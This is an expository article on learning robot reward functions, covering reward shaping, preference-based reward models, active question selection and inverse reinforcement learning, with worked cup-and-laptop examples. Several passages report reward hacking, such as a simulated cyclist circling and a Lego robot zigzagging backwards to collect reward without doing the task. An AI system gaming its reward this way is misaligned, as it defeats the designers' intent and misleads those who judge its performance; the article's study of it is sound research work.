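# Learning reward functions for robot behaviour from human preferences and natural language

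## Reward functions for robots and why they are hard to write

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a robot's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, training adjusts the behaviour to make that number as high as possible. The reward is the only part of this process that specifies the task. An engineer who wants an arm to carry a cup sensibly across a desk has to express that as a formula over quantities a computer can measure. Even professionals are rather bad at this. For more than two decades, researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the reward function instead, from people's demonstrations, their choices between two motions or their plain words.

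### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the robot is in a *state*. For an arm, this might be its joint angles and speeds and the positions of the objects on the desk. The robot takes an *action*, such as a set of motor torques, and a new state follows. A *policy*, now usually a neural network, maps what the robot observes to what it does. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task or in part of one.

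The reward function gives a number at every step, but training does not maximise the number at any single step. It maximises the *discounted return*, a sum over the whole trajectory in which later rewards count for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

τ is the trajectory, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value when γ is 0.99 and practically none when γ is 0.8. People who write rewards tend to forget that the target is a sum, so this point will be important in what follows.

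A common way to write a reward is as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as the time it took or its distance from some object:

R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

Each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Language models that write reward functions as programs mostly use this form too, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Eureka* for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. It adds 0.5 times a score for the rotation to 0.3 times a score for how close the fingertips are, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on the object's spinning speed.

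### A cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup across a desk on which a laptop lies open. Two features matter: the seconds the trip takes, and the seconds the cup spends near the laptop. Both are costs, so the reward is

R = −w₁ × (seconds taken) − w₂ × (seconds near the laptop).

For simplicity there is no discounting. The arm can take one of two paths. Path A swings wide, and path B cuts across.

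| | Seconds taken | Seconds near laptop | Reward with weights (1, 2) | Reward with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 4 | 0.5 | −4 − 1 = **−5** | −8 − 0.5 = −8.5 |
| Path B | 3 | 1.5 | −3 − 3 = −6 | −6 − 1.5 = **−7.5** |

The arm should take path A with weights (1, 2) and path B with weights (2, 1), because R(A) − R(B) = w₂ − w₁. Path A takes one second longer than path B but spends one second less near the laptop, so it has the higher reward exactly when a second near the laptop counts for more than a second of travel time.

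Most people would probably want path A, but few could say whether a second near the laptop is two, five or thirty times as bad as a second of delay, and the formula needs a number. With only two paths, almost any weights with w₂ above w₁ will select path A. But a real arm can take a continuum of paths, and the exact ratio of the weights determines how wide it swings. Anything the author left out of the formula also has no effect on the score. For instance, the formula has no feature for tilting the cup, so an arm that spills coffee over the desk at a safe distance from the laptop receives no penalty for the spill.

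### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

Engineers can avoid choosing weights by rewarding only the outcome, with 1 if the cup arrives intact and 0 if it does not. They call such a reward *sparse*. It is easy to specify correctly because it doesn't depend on how the robot does the task, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random. If none of its first ten thousand attempts delivers the cup, they all score 0, and the training algorithm has no basis for ranking them.

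A *dense* reward gives feedback throughout the task, for example a little more reward for every centimetre the cup moves towards its destination. Adding such intermediate rewards to help learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can let a robot learn in an afternoon what it would otherwise never learn. However, the robot can also learn to collect the intermediate rewards without completing the task. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not penalising it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on half of every lap and lost none on the other half.

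Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to shaping terms that are not potential-based. Potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping without this guarantee. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the designer's trade-off between a reward that is easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer wants and one that is well matched but too sparse to learn from.

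### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The circling bicycle is one example, and it also happens with physical robots. In 2004, researchers trained a Lego Mindstorms robot to stay on a marked path. It had three actions (forward, left and right), and they expected it to drive along the path and follow its turns. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of actions. It then went back and forth along the first straight stretch, staying on the path but never reaching a bend. The researchers had to add a bonus for moving forward to the reward.

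That robot worked properly and learned well, but its reward was wrong. More training or a better algorithm may fix an ordinary failure to learn, but in reward hacking, more training can make the robot better at exploiting the faulty reward. Researchers have since measured this effect on standard robot benchmarks.

The cup formula has the same kind of flaw. Both of its terms are penalties that accumulate over time, so the best possible score is zero, and an arm that ends the attempt by dropping the cup immediately scores very close to that. The formula works for comparing paths that deliver the cup. To train a robot from scratch, the engineer would have to add a bonus for delivery and choose a third weight for it.

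### How practitioners design rewards

In practice, engineers write a reward, train a policy, look at what it does, then change the reward and start again. The survey usually cited to show how common this is comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). According to *Eureka* (Ma and colleagues), which cites the survey, 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% "indicate that their designed rewards are sub-optimal" and that they lead to unintended behaviour.

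Booth and colleagues polled 24 people from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, who had all designed a reward function within the previous year. Twelve had most recently worked on a robotics task. Of the 24, 22 (92%) said they had used trial and error to refine the reward. The sample is small and the respondents chose to take part, but the result agrees with a separate literature review. Booth and colleagues report that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, found that every publication they surveyed described designing its reward by trial and error.

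The second figure, 89%, is less well supported. The survey question was about the agent's behaviour rather than its reward: "Did you observe suboptimal behavior after training your agent?" Respondents could choose more than one answer. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had closed it. Thirteen had seen performance level off too low and had changed the reward, and eleven had seen the same and had changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Four answered no. The 89% probably comes from dividing the 31 yes answers by all 35 answers, which counts answers rather than people. Since four of the 24 respondents answered no, at most 20 (83%) saw suboptimal behaviour, and those who changed only the algorithm may have had no problem with their reward. The answer closest to reward hacking is the first, chosen by seven of the 24 (29%).

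An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that rewards go wrong. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's task was to eat as often as possible within 200 steps. Food was in one corner and water in another, the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. Participants chose only four numbers for the reward, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so that poor learning could not explain a failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to capture the task, and many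 of those rewards would have passed a test on the easier layout.

One participant's reasoning shows how this happens. They gave the best state, fed and not thirsty, a reward of 1, and the worst, hungry and thirsty, −1. Hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and fed but thirsty got −0.35. This ranking is reasonable enough, but training maximises the sum of rewards. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step and never risks getting thirsty on the way back from the food, so the best policy under this reward is never to eat. In their remarks while working, 83% of participants judged states one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up.

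These results may not carry over to robotics projects, because most of the participants were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they spent only an hour in an unfamiliar grid world. An engineer who could watch a robot for several weeks would notice if the agent never ate. But the task was also far simpler than a robot's. Participants did not need to shape the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one, yet 97% of them did.

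Even with careful observation, a reward function tuned by trial and error until it works with one algorithm may not work with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 107 of the participants' reward functions under four learning algorithms. For most pairs of algorithms, the rankings of the reward functions were nearly unrelated. One reward function averaged a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. They also ranked 5,196 reward functions under different discount factors and learning rates, and again found almost no agreement between the rankings. When an engineer reports that a reward function works, it may work partly because it suits one set of training settings.

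Faults are also hard to spot by reading the formula. In the example from *Eureka*, the penalty on spinning is largest just above a threshold speed of 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1.5 it has shrunk by more than 99%, so it hardly discourages fast spinning. This may have done no harm in training, but a reader couldn't tell from the weight of −0.2 that the penalty shrinks. A more direct check is to take a few trajectories, calculate their rewards and see whether the better one scores higher, as in the table for the cup. Only two of the 24 survey respondents did anything like this. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a metric of reward alignment for practitioners.

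### Where else the reward could come from

A person who cannot name the right weights for the cup can still recognise the better path, so researchers can show people pairs of trajectories, ask which they prefer, and fit the reward to their answers. They can also have someone guide the arm along a good path, or push it away from the laptop in mid-motion, and infer a reward that would explain what the person did. A third approach treats what people say, such as "keep it away from the computer", as evidence about the weights. A fourth keeps the formula but uses a language model to write it as code and revise it based on how the trained policy behaves. A more recent approach trains one general model on a large amount of robot video, so that it can score a robot's progress on a task from video of the attempt. Some researchers skip the separate reward model and use people's preferences to adjust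 the policy directly.

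## Learning the reward from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of trajectories, which they usually watch as short video clips. The learned reward function, called a *reward model*, is now usually a neural network. The robot is then trained with it just as it would be with a formula written by an engineer.

### Why ask for comparisons

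Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but perhaps can't demonstrate it. One of their examples is a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward for this as a function of the robot's sensors, but most people can recognise a scrambled egg. To demonstrate the task, someone would have to control the robot throughout, which is hard when it has many joints or a body unlike a human's. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, raise the same difficulty for robot arms and aggressive driving manoeuvres. They add that people also struggle to assign a numerical reward to a motion.

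In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık values pairwise comparisons mainly because they let more people teach robots. The standard way to adapt a general robot model to a new task is to record hundreds of expert demonstrations, usually by remote control. Ordinary users at home can't do that, but they can say which of two motions they prefer.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, although a score out of ten would carry more information than a choice. To rule out human inconsistency, they also trained a network to predict the exact total reward of each clip, which a program supplied. This worked much worse than learning from comparisons on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

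### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice is evidence about the reward only under some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Give each trajectory a positive strength s, and let the chance of choosing a trajectory be its share of the total:

P(A preferred) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

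Rewards can be negative and strengths cannot, so let the strength be the exponential of the reward, s = exp(R). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R(A)) then gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other.

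Adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory changes none of the model's predictions, so comparisons can't determine the zero point. The unit of reward does have a meaning, because the model predicts that when two trajectories differ in reward by 1, the person will choose the trajectory with the higher reward 73% of the time. Many papers also multiply the rewards by a number, β, which is large for a person who chooses consistently and small for one who chooses erratically. Doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling every reward, so the person's answers alone can't distinguish the two.

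To fit the model, write y = 1 if the person chose A and y = 0 if they chose B. If the answers are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

Loss = −Σ [ y log P(A preferred) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. This is the standard loss for training a two-class classifier, so existing software can fit a reward model with little adaptation. In the cup example, weights (1, 2) give path A a reward of −5 and path B a reward of −6, so the model predicts A with probability 0.73. An answer of A then adds 0.31 to the loss, and an answer of B adds 1.31. With weights (2, 1), these two amounts swap. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) − R(B) is P(A preferred) − y, so an answer the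 model predicted with near certainty hardly changes the fitted rewards, while an answer it thought unlikely changes them a lot.

Using a neural network requires one more assumption, because training needs a reward at every step but the person judges the clip as a whole. Christiano and colleagues assume that a clip's reward is the undiscounted sum of the network's outputs at each step. The network must therefore learn which moments led to the preference by fitting step-by-step rewards whose sums agree with hundreds of choices. Whether people judge a clip by summing rewards is open to dispute. Some methods that dispense with the reward model assume instead that people judge how far each action fell short of the best one available.

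People also sometimes click the wrong clip by mistake. With the plain loss, one wrong click on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, as much as 30 of the unsurprising answers above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the answer. This limits the loss from a wrong click to about 3. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

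### The training loop

If people judged a fixed set of clips once, the reward model would be reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips. The policy would soon move on to behaviour that nobody had judged. Christiano and colleagues therefore alternate between training and asking:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the program cuts its trajectories into clips one or two seconds long. At the start the policy is random, and a quarter of all the robotics comparisons come from this stage.
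2. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show. Three reward networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the answers, predict the winner of each pair. The program keeps the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
3. A person watches the two clips and chooses one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". This takes three to five seconds on average.
4. The program refits the three networks to the answers collected so far.
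5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the average of the three networks' outputs. The improved policy produces new clips, and the loop returns to the first step.

In practice these processes run at the same time. The rate of questions falls during training, and for the robotics tasks it has halved by two million steps.

When the researchers instead asked all the questions at the beginning, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the task, and training to maximise that part produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated forever.

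### What the 2017 experiments showed

Most of the experiments used benchmark tasks that come with a score, the *reference reward*. The researchers hid this score from the learning algorithm and used it only to judge the trained policies. The last three tasks in the table had no reward function.

| Task | Who answered | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks, such as hopping and reaching | Contractors, or one of the researchers for two tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the reference reward |
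| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most games, but often short of training on the reference reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | The researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged running robot moving on one leg | The researchers | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving game, staying level with other cars | The researchers | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

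The contractors spent 30 minutes to five hours on each task and saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing. So by 2017 human answers were cheap enough to use with modern reinforcement learning. Earlier work had shown this only for much simpler tasks.

The robotics result is less direct evidence about people's preferences than it first appears, because the contractors' instructions were close to the reference reward. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker. The researchers also removed the penalties on large motor torques from the reference rewards, because a person can't see torque in a video. The robotics tasks show that several hundred two-way choices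 can teach a policy a known criterion, at least in the single run with human answers for each task. The backflips are better evidence that the method can teach something nobody has put into a formula, although the researchers judged the clips themselves and could assess the result only by watching it.

Christiano and colleagues also used *simulated raters*, programs that answer in place of a person, using the reference reward. With 1,400 simulated answers per robotics task, the policies scored slightly higher than policies trained directly on the reference reward. This is likely because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes it denser. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than simulated ones because people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The reference reward also had a bonus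 for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

With the same number of answers, the robotics policies did much worse when people compared single steps instead of clips. Each answer about a longer clip provided more information, but less per second of video. People needed some time to understand what was happening, so their answering time grew in proportion to clip length only once the clips were long enough. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that range.

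### How PEBBLE reduced the number of questions

Two parts of this loop waste human effort. The early clips show a robot moving at random, so it is hard to prefer one clip to another. The reinforcement learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used also learn only from the policy's most recent behaviour, so training takes longer and needs more questions. They chose such algorithms because the reward model keeps changing, which makes the reward values stored with old experience out of date.

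In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained the robot to explore before asking people to compare clips. They rewarded it for reaching states far from those it had already visited, using the logarithm of the distance to one of the nearest visited states. As a result, the first clips people saw contained varied and fairly coherent movements. They also switched to an algorithm that stores all past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each time the reward model changed, the program recalculated the reward of every stored step so that the old experience stayed usable.

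On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE learned from 1,400 answers from a simulated rater and performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the reference reward. The researchers' updated version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own algorithm trained on the reference reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the reference reward on six simulated manipulation tasks. On the hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot, recalculating the old rewards improved performance greatly, and the exploration phase improved it further.

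Lee and colleagues then answered questions themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment. Neither team had a numerical measure of a good backflip, so the comparison is only a rough indication of progress. Lee and colleagues also found reward hacking in a widely used benchmark. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's reward got the maximum score while walking on only one leg. With 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both.

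### Which question to ask next

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that an answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information. Most answers carry much less, because the model could partly predict them or the person was guessing. The choice of pairs therefore greatly affects how many questions a person has to answer.

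If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a program can keep a probability for every possible set of weights and update it with Bayes' rule after each answer. The new probability of a set of weights is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the answer under those weights. Sadigh and colleagues also used these probabilities to choose the questions. Their method, which they called *volume removal*, generates two motions that the robot could physically carry out, chosen so that the answer is expected to remove as much probability as possible from the space of weights. In simulated driving, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions without using the current probabilities.

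Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that the best possible question under this criterion is to show the same motion twice. A person who sees two identical clips has to guess, and every set of weights gives that guess a probability of 0.5. Every set therefore loses half its probability before rescaling, so the question scores well on the criterion even though the relative probabilities have not changed. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually got stuck on some other question before it found this one. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. In one illustration, a method that halves the range of possible speeds asks whether the person would like the robot to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

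Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest *mutual information* between the answer and the weights:

Information = H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. If the person picks one of the two options with probability p, their answer has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is high when the person's answer is hard to predict from the current belief. The second is high when the person would be unsure even if the weights were known, so subtracting it penalises questions that are hard for the person to answer.

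For the cup, suppose the weights are equally likely to be (1, 2) or (2, 1). The chance that the person prefers path A is 0.73 under (1, 2) and 0.27 under (2, 1). The average is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. The answer has an entropy of 0.84 bits under either set of weights, so the question is expected to provide 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits of information.

If the person chooses A, Bayes' rule gives

P((1, 2) | A) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

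A second answer for A raises this to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88. Each answer for A multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 2) by about 2.7, and each answer for B divides them by the same factor.

More extreme paths make a better question. Suppose path C takes six seconds and stays clear of the laptop, and path D takes three seconds, all of them near it. C's reward is higher than D's by 3 under weights (1, 2) and lower by 3 under (2, 1).

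| Pair shown | Chance of choosing the first, weights (1, 2) | Chance of choosing the first, weights (2, 1) | Information in bits | Belief in (1, 2) after one answer for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| C and D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same score, because on average each answer has probability 0.5. Mutual information is highest for C and D, which is also the easiest pair for a person to judge. One answer about C and D shifts the belief more than two answers about A and B.

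Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people on driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 people on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each criterion and mixed in random order. People found the mutual-information questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the motion produced by the reward learned from those questions. The researchers had asked people to rank the features beforehand so that their answers would be consistent, which probably helped both methods. Bıyık later described the mutual-information method as ten times as data-efficient as volume removal and other methods of the time.

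The program can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. Each question uses something, such as the person's time, so the program should stop once even the best question is expected to add too little information to justify asking it. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for their criterion, because earlier answers can only reduce what a later question is expected to add. If a question had to add at least 0.2 bits to be justified, the question about A and B would not be worth asking even at the start. They also tried adding an "about equal" button, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation.

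All this requires sampling many plausible reward functions, which is easy with a handful of weights but takes much more computation with a neural network. Christiano and colleagues therefore used disagreement between three networks, which they called a crude approximation. Disagreement usually reflects only which clip each network predicts the person will prefer. A network with weights (1, 2) and one with weights (2, 1) would disagree equally about both pairs of paths, so this measure could not identify C and D as the better question. Evidence that it helps is also mixed. On some of the 2017 tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random, while Lee and colleagues found that it helped with the four-legged robot but not with simpler ones.

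Zhou and Biyik have since found a faster way to sample networks. They train a network briefly at the start and keep only the few directions that account for most of the movement in its parameters. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the belief along these directions after each answer. Sampling from that belief gives enough plausible reward networks to calculate mutual information. On standard control benchmarks, the method needed no more answers than four established ways of estimating uncertainty and ran much faster. The policies trained on its rewards were competitive with those from the other methods, so the clearest gain so far is in computing time.

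### Designing the scene as well as the question

In one task from *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table cluttered with fruit, a laptop, headphones and other objects, and has to learn which of them to avoid. If the laptop is in a far corner where no reasonable path would go, comparing even the best pair of paths may not show whether the robot should avoid it. *CRED* therefore lets the program rearrange the scene before asking for a comparison.

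The method has an inner and an outer search. For a given arrangement of objects, the inner search samples sets of weights from the current belief and keeps a few that are very different from each other. It plans the best path for each set and finds the pair of paths with the highest mutual information. The outer search tries different arrangements and keeps the one whose best pair is most informative. The person then compares, for example, the path the robot would take if they cared mostly about the laptop with the path it would take if they cared mostly about speed.

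With ten simulated raters, the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the table task passed 0.95 within ten questions and reached 0.98. Removing either the search over scenes or the paths planned for different weights worsened the results or slowed learning.

Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people, who answered six questions per task. On the table task, CRED's median correlation with the true reward was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for a method that chose among randomly generated paths in random scenes and 0.51 for one that varied the path that looked best so far. On a second task, in which a delivery robot had to choose between routes over different surfaces, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences in accuracy were. People rated CRED's questions as easier to answer than those of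 the other two methods.

The researchers chose the "true reward" in this study. They told participants to keep the cup away from electronics and wrote down weights to represent that instruction, because they needed a known answer to calculate a correlation. The study therefore measured how well the questions recovered a preference that participants had been given, rather than one of their own. Six questions were enough because the features were already specified and the program had only a few weights to find. Six answers contain at most six bits of information, which would be of little help in fitting a neural network that also has to learn the features.

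### Results on physical robots

Physical robots can't practise for millions of steps between questions, as simulated ones can. Bıyık also concedes that easy feedback tends to carry little information, so learning from it may take many more rounds than learning from demonstrations. Researchers working with physical robots have mostly dealt with these limits by learning few parameters or by starting from a policy that already works. Bıyık and others have combined comparisons and ratings to fit the gait of a leg exoskeleton to its wearer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues asked people to name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and to make separate comparisons on each. This approach beat methods based on a single overall comparison on tasks that included folding shorts and setting a table. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons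 between videos from many robots to train one general reward model.

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used scores instead of comparisons to train a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables with an ordinary knife. The robot first learned from 50 to 200 demonstrations. An expert then labelled the thickness of the peel every half second and scored each stroke as a whole for qualities such as smoothness. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels and scores, and used its rewards to fit small corrections to the robot's movements. Before the corrections, the robot succeeded on three of five apples and four of five potatoes. Afterwards it succeeded on all five of each, though with so few trials the gain could be chance. The average quality score rose more clearly, from 3.8 to 7.1 for apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 for potatoes.

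Lin and colleagues call their method preference-based, but its success is some evidence against the claim that people can't give useful scores. The reward model ranked more than 90% of pairs of unseen examples in the same order as the expert had. It helped that a single expert followed fixed criteria, and the researchers don't claim that untrained users would be as consistent. Detailed labels also seem to have been important. When the robot learned from one reward per stroke instead of one per step, it succeeded on two of five apples and none of the potatoes, which was worse than before the corrections. An overall comparison of two strokes would have given it even less information about where the knife went wrong.

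## Inferring the reward from demonstrations and corrections

A person who guides the robot arm along a path chooses it over every other path the arm could have taken, whereas a comparison involves only one alternative. In the cup example, if someone prefers path A to path B, w₂ must be greater than w₁. If path A is the best of all four paths, it must also beat path C, which takes six seconds and stays clear of the laptop, so w₂ must be less than four times w₁. A good demonstration of path A therefore shows that the penalty for a second near the laptop is between one and four times the penalty for a second of delay. With more paths to choose from, these bounds narrow. Choosing one path out of a thousand can provide up to ten bits of information, while a comparison provides at most one.

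People already teach each other by demonstration. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out that anyone teaching a young adult to drive shows them how, rather than telling them the reward function.

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. *Behavioural cloning* does this by training a policy to take the action the person took in each state. But on a highway, for example, the traffic is different every time, so repeating an expert driver's movements would not work. A reward function can still apply when the situation changes, and inferring one from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

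### Matching the expert's feature averages

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from behaviour that they assumed to be optimal. They described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. The choice is necessary because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

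Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without identifying the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature over its trajectories. If the robot's feature expectations are close to the expert's, its return must be close too, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm works as follows:

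1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and those of an arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, and estimate its feature expectations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is very small.

The robot can then pick one of the policies at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring its averages close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The final weights may still be wrong, which matters if someone wants to reuse the reward on another task.

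### The maximum-entropy model

Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no trajectory more than matching the averages requires. When actions have predictable results, this gives

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

The probability of a trajectory is exp(R)/Z, where R is the trajectory's reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. If there are only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

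To fit the weights, make the demonstrations as probable as possible. For one demonstration d, the logarithm of its probability is

log P(d) = w₁φ₁(d) + w₂φ₂(d) + … − log Z

The slope of the weighted sum with respect to w₁ is φ₁(d). The slope of log Z is

(1/Z) Σ φ₁(τ) exp(R(τ)) = Σ P(τ) φ₁(τ)

This is the average of the first feature under the model. The same holds for every weight, so after averaging over the demonstrations,

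gradient = average feature in the demonstrations − average feature under the model

A feature's weight goes up if the demonstrations contain more of that feature on average than the model predicts, and stops changing when the two averages agree. Abbeel and Ng used the same matching condition.

In the cup example, the features are the negatives of the seconds taken and the seconds spent near the laptop. The weights start at (1, 1), and the person demonstrates path A.

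| | Seconds taken | Seconds near laptop | Probability with weights (1, 1) | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Path B | 3 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Path C | 6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Path D | 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The average trip under the starting weights takes 3.68 seconds, including 1.09 seconds near the laptop. The gradient for w₁ is −4 + 3.68 = −0.32, and for w₂ it is −0.5 + 1.09 = 0.59. A step of size 1 gives weights of (0.68, 1.59), so a second near the laptop now counts 2.3 times as much as a second of delay. If every demonstration follows path A, further steps will keep increasing its probability by making the weights larger, so in practice the program has to stop early or penalise large weights.

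The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a program usually can't list them all. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of the remaining routes from each state. They then worked forwards to calculate each state's expected number of visits under the model, which gives the feature averages.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The model predicted routes for 7,403 trips that were not in the training data, given each trip's start and destination. On average, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was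 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77% for one that applied the exponential rule at each junction instead of to whole routes. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first road, applying the rule at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each.

### When the demonstrations are poor

The taxi drivers were doing their normal job in a vehicle they knew well, whereas demonstrating a task on a robot arm means pushing its joints by hand or steering it remotely. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) note in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that some people who are good at a task struggle to demonstrate it this way. Others can't do the task well at all, because of an impairment or a lack of precision.

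The maximum-entropy model allows for occasional mistakes, but it treats a consistent fault in the demonstrations as a preference. If the teacher follows path A but takes six seconds because the arm is stiff, the gradient for w₁ is −6 + 3.68 = −2.32. The same step as before changes w₁ from 1 to −1.32, so the robot would earn more reward for taking longer.

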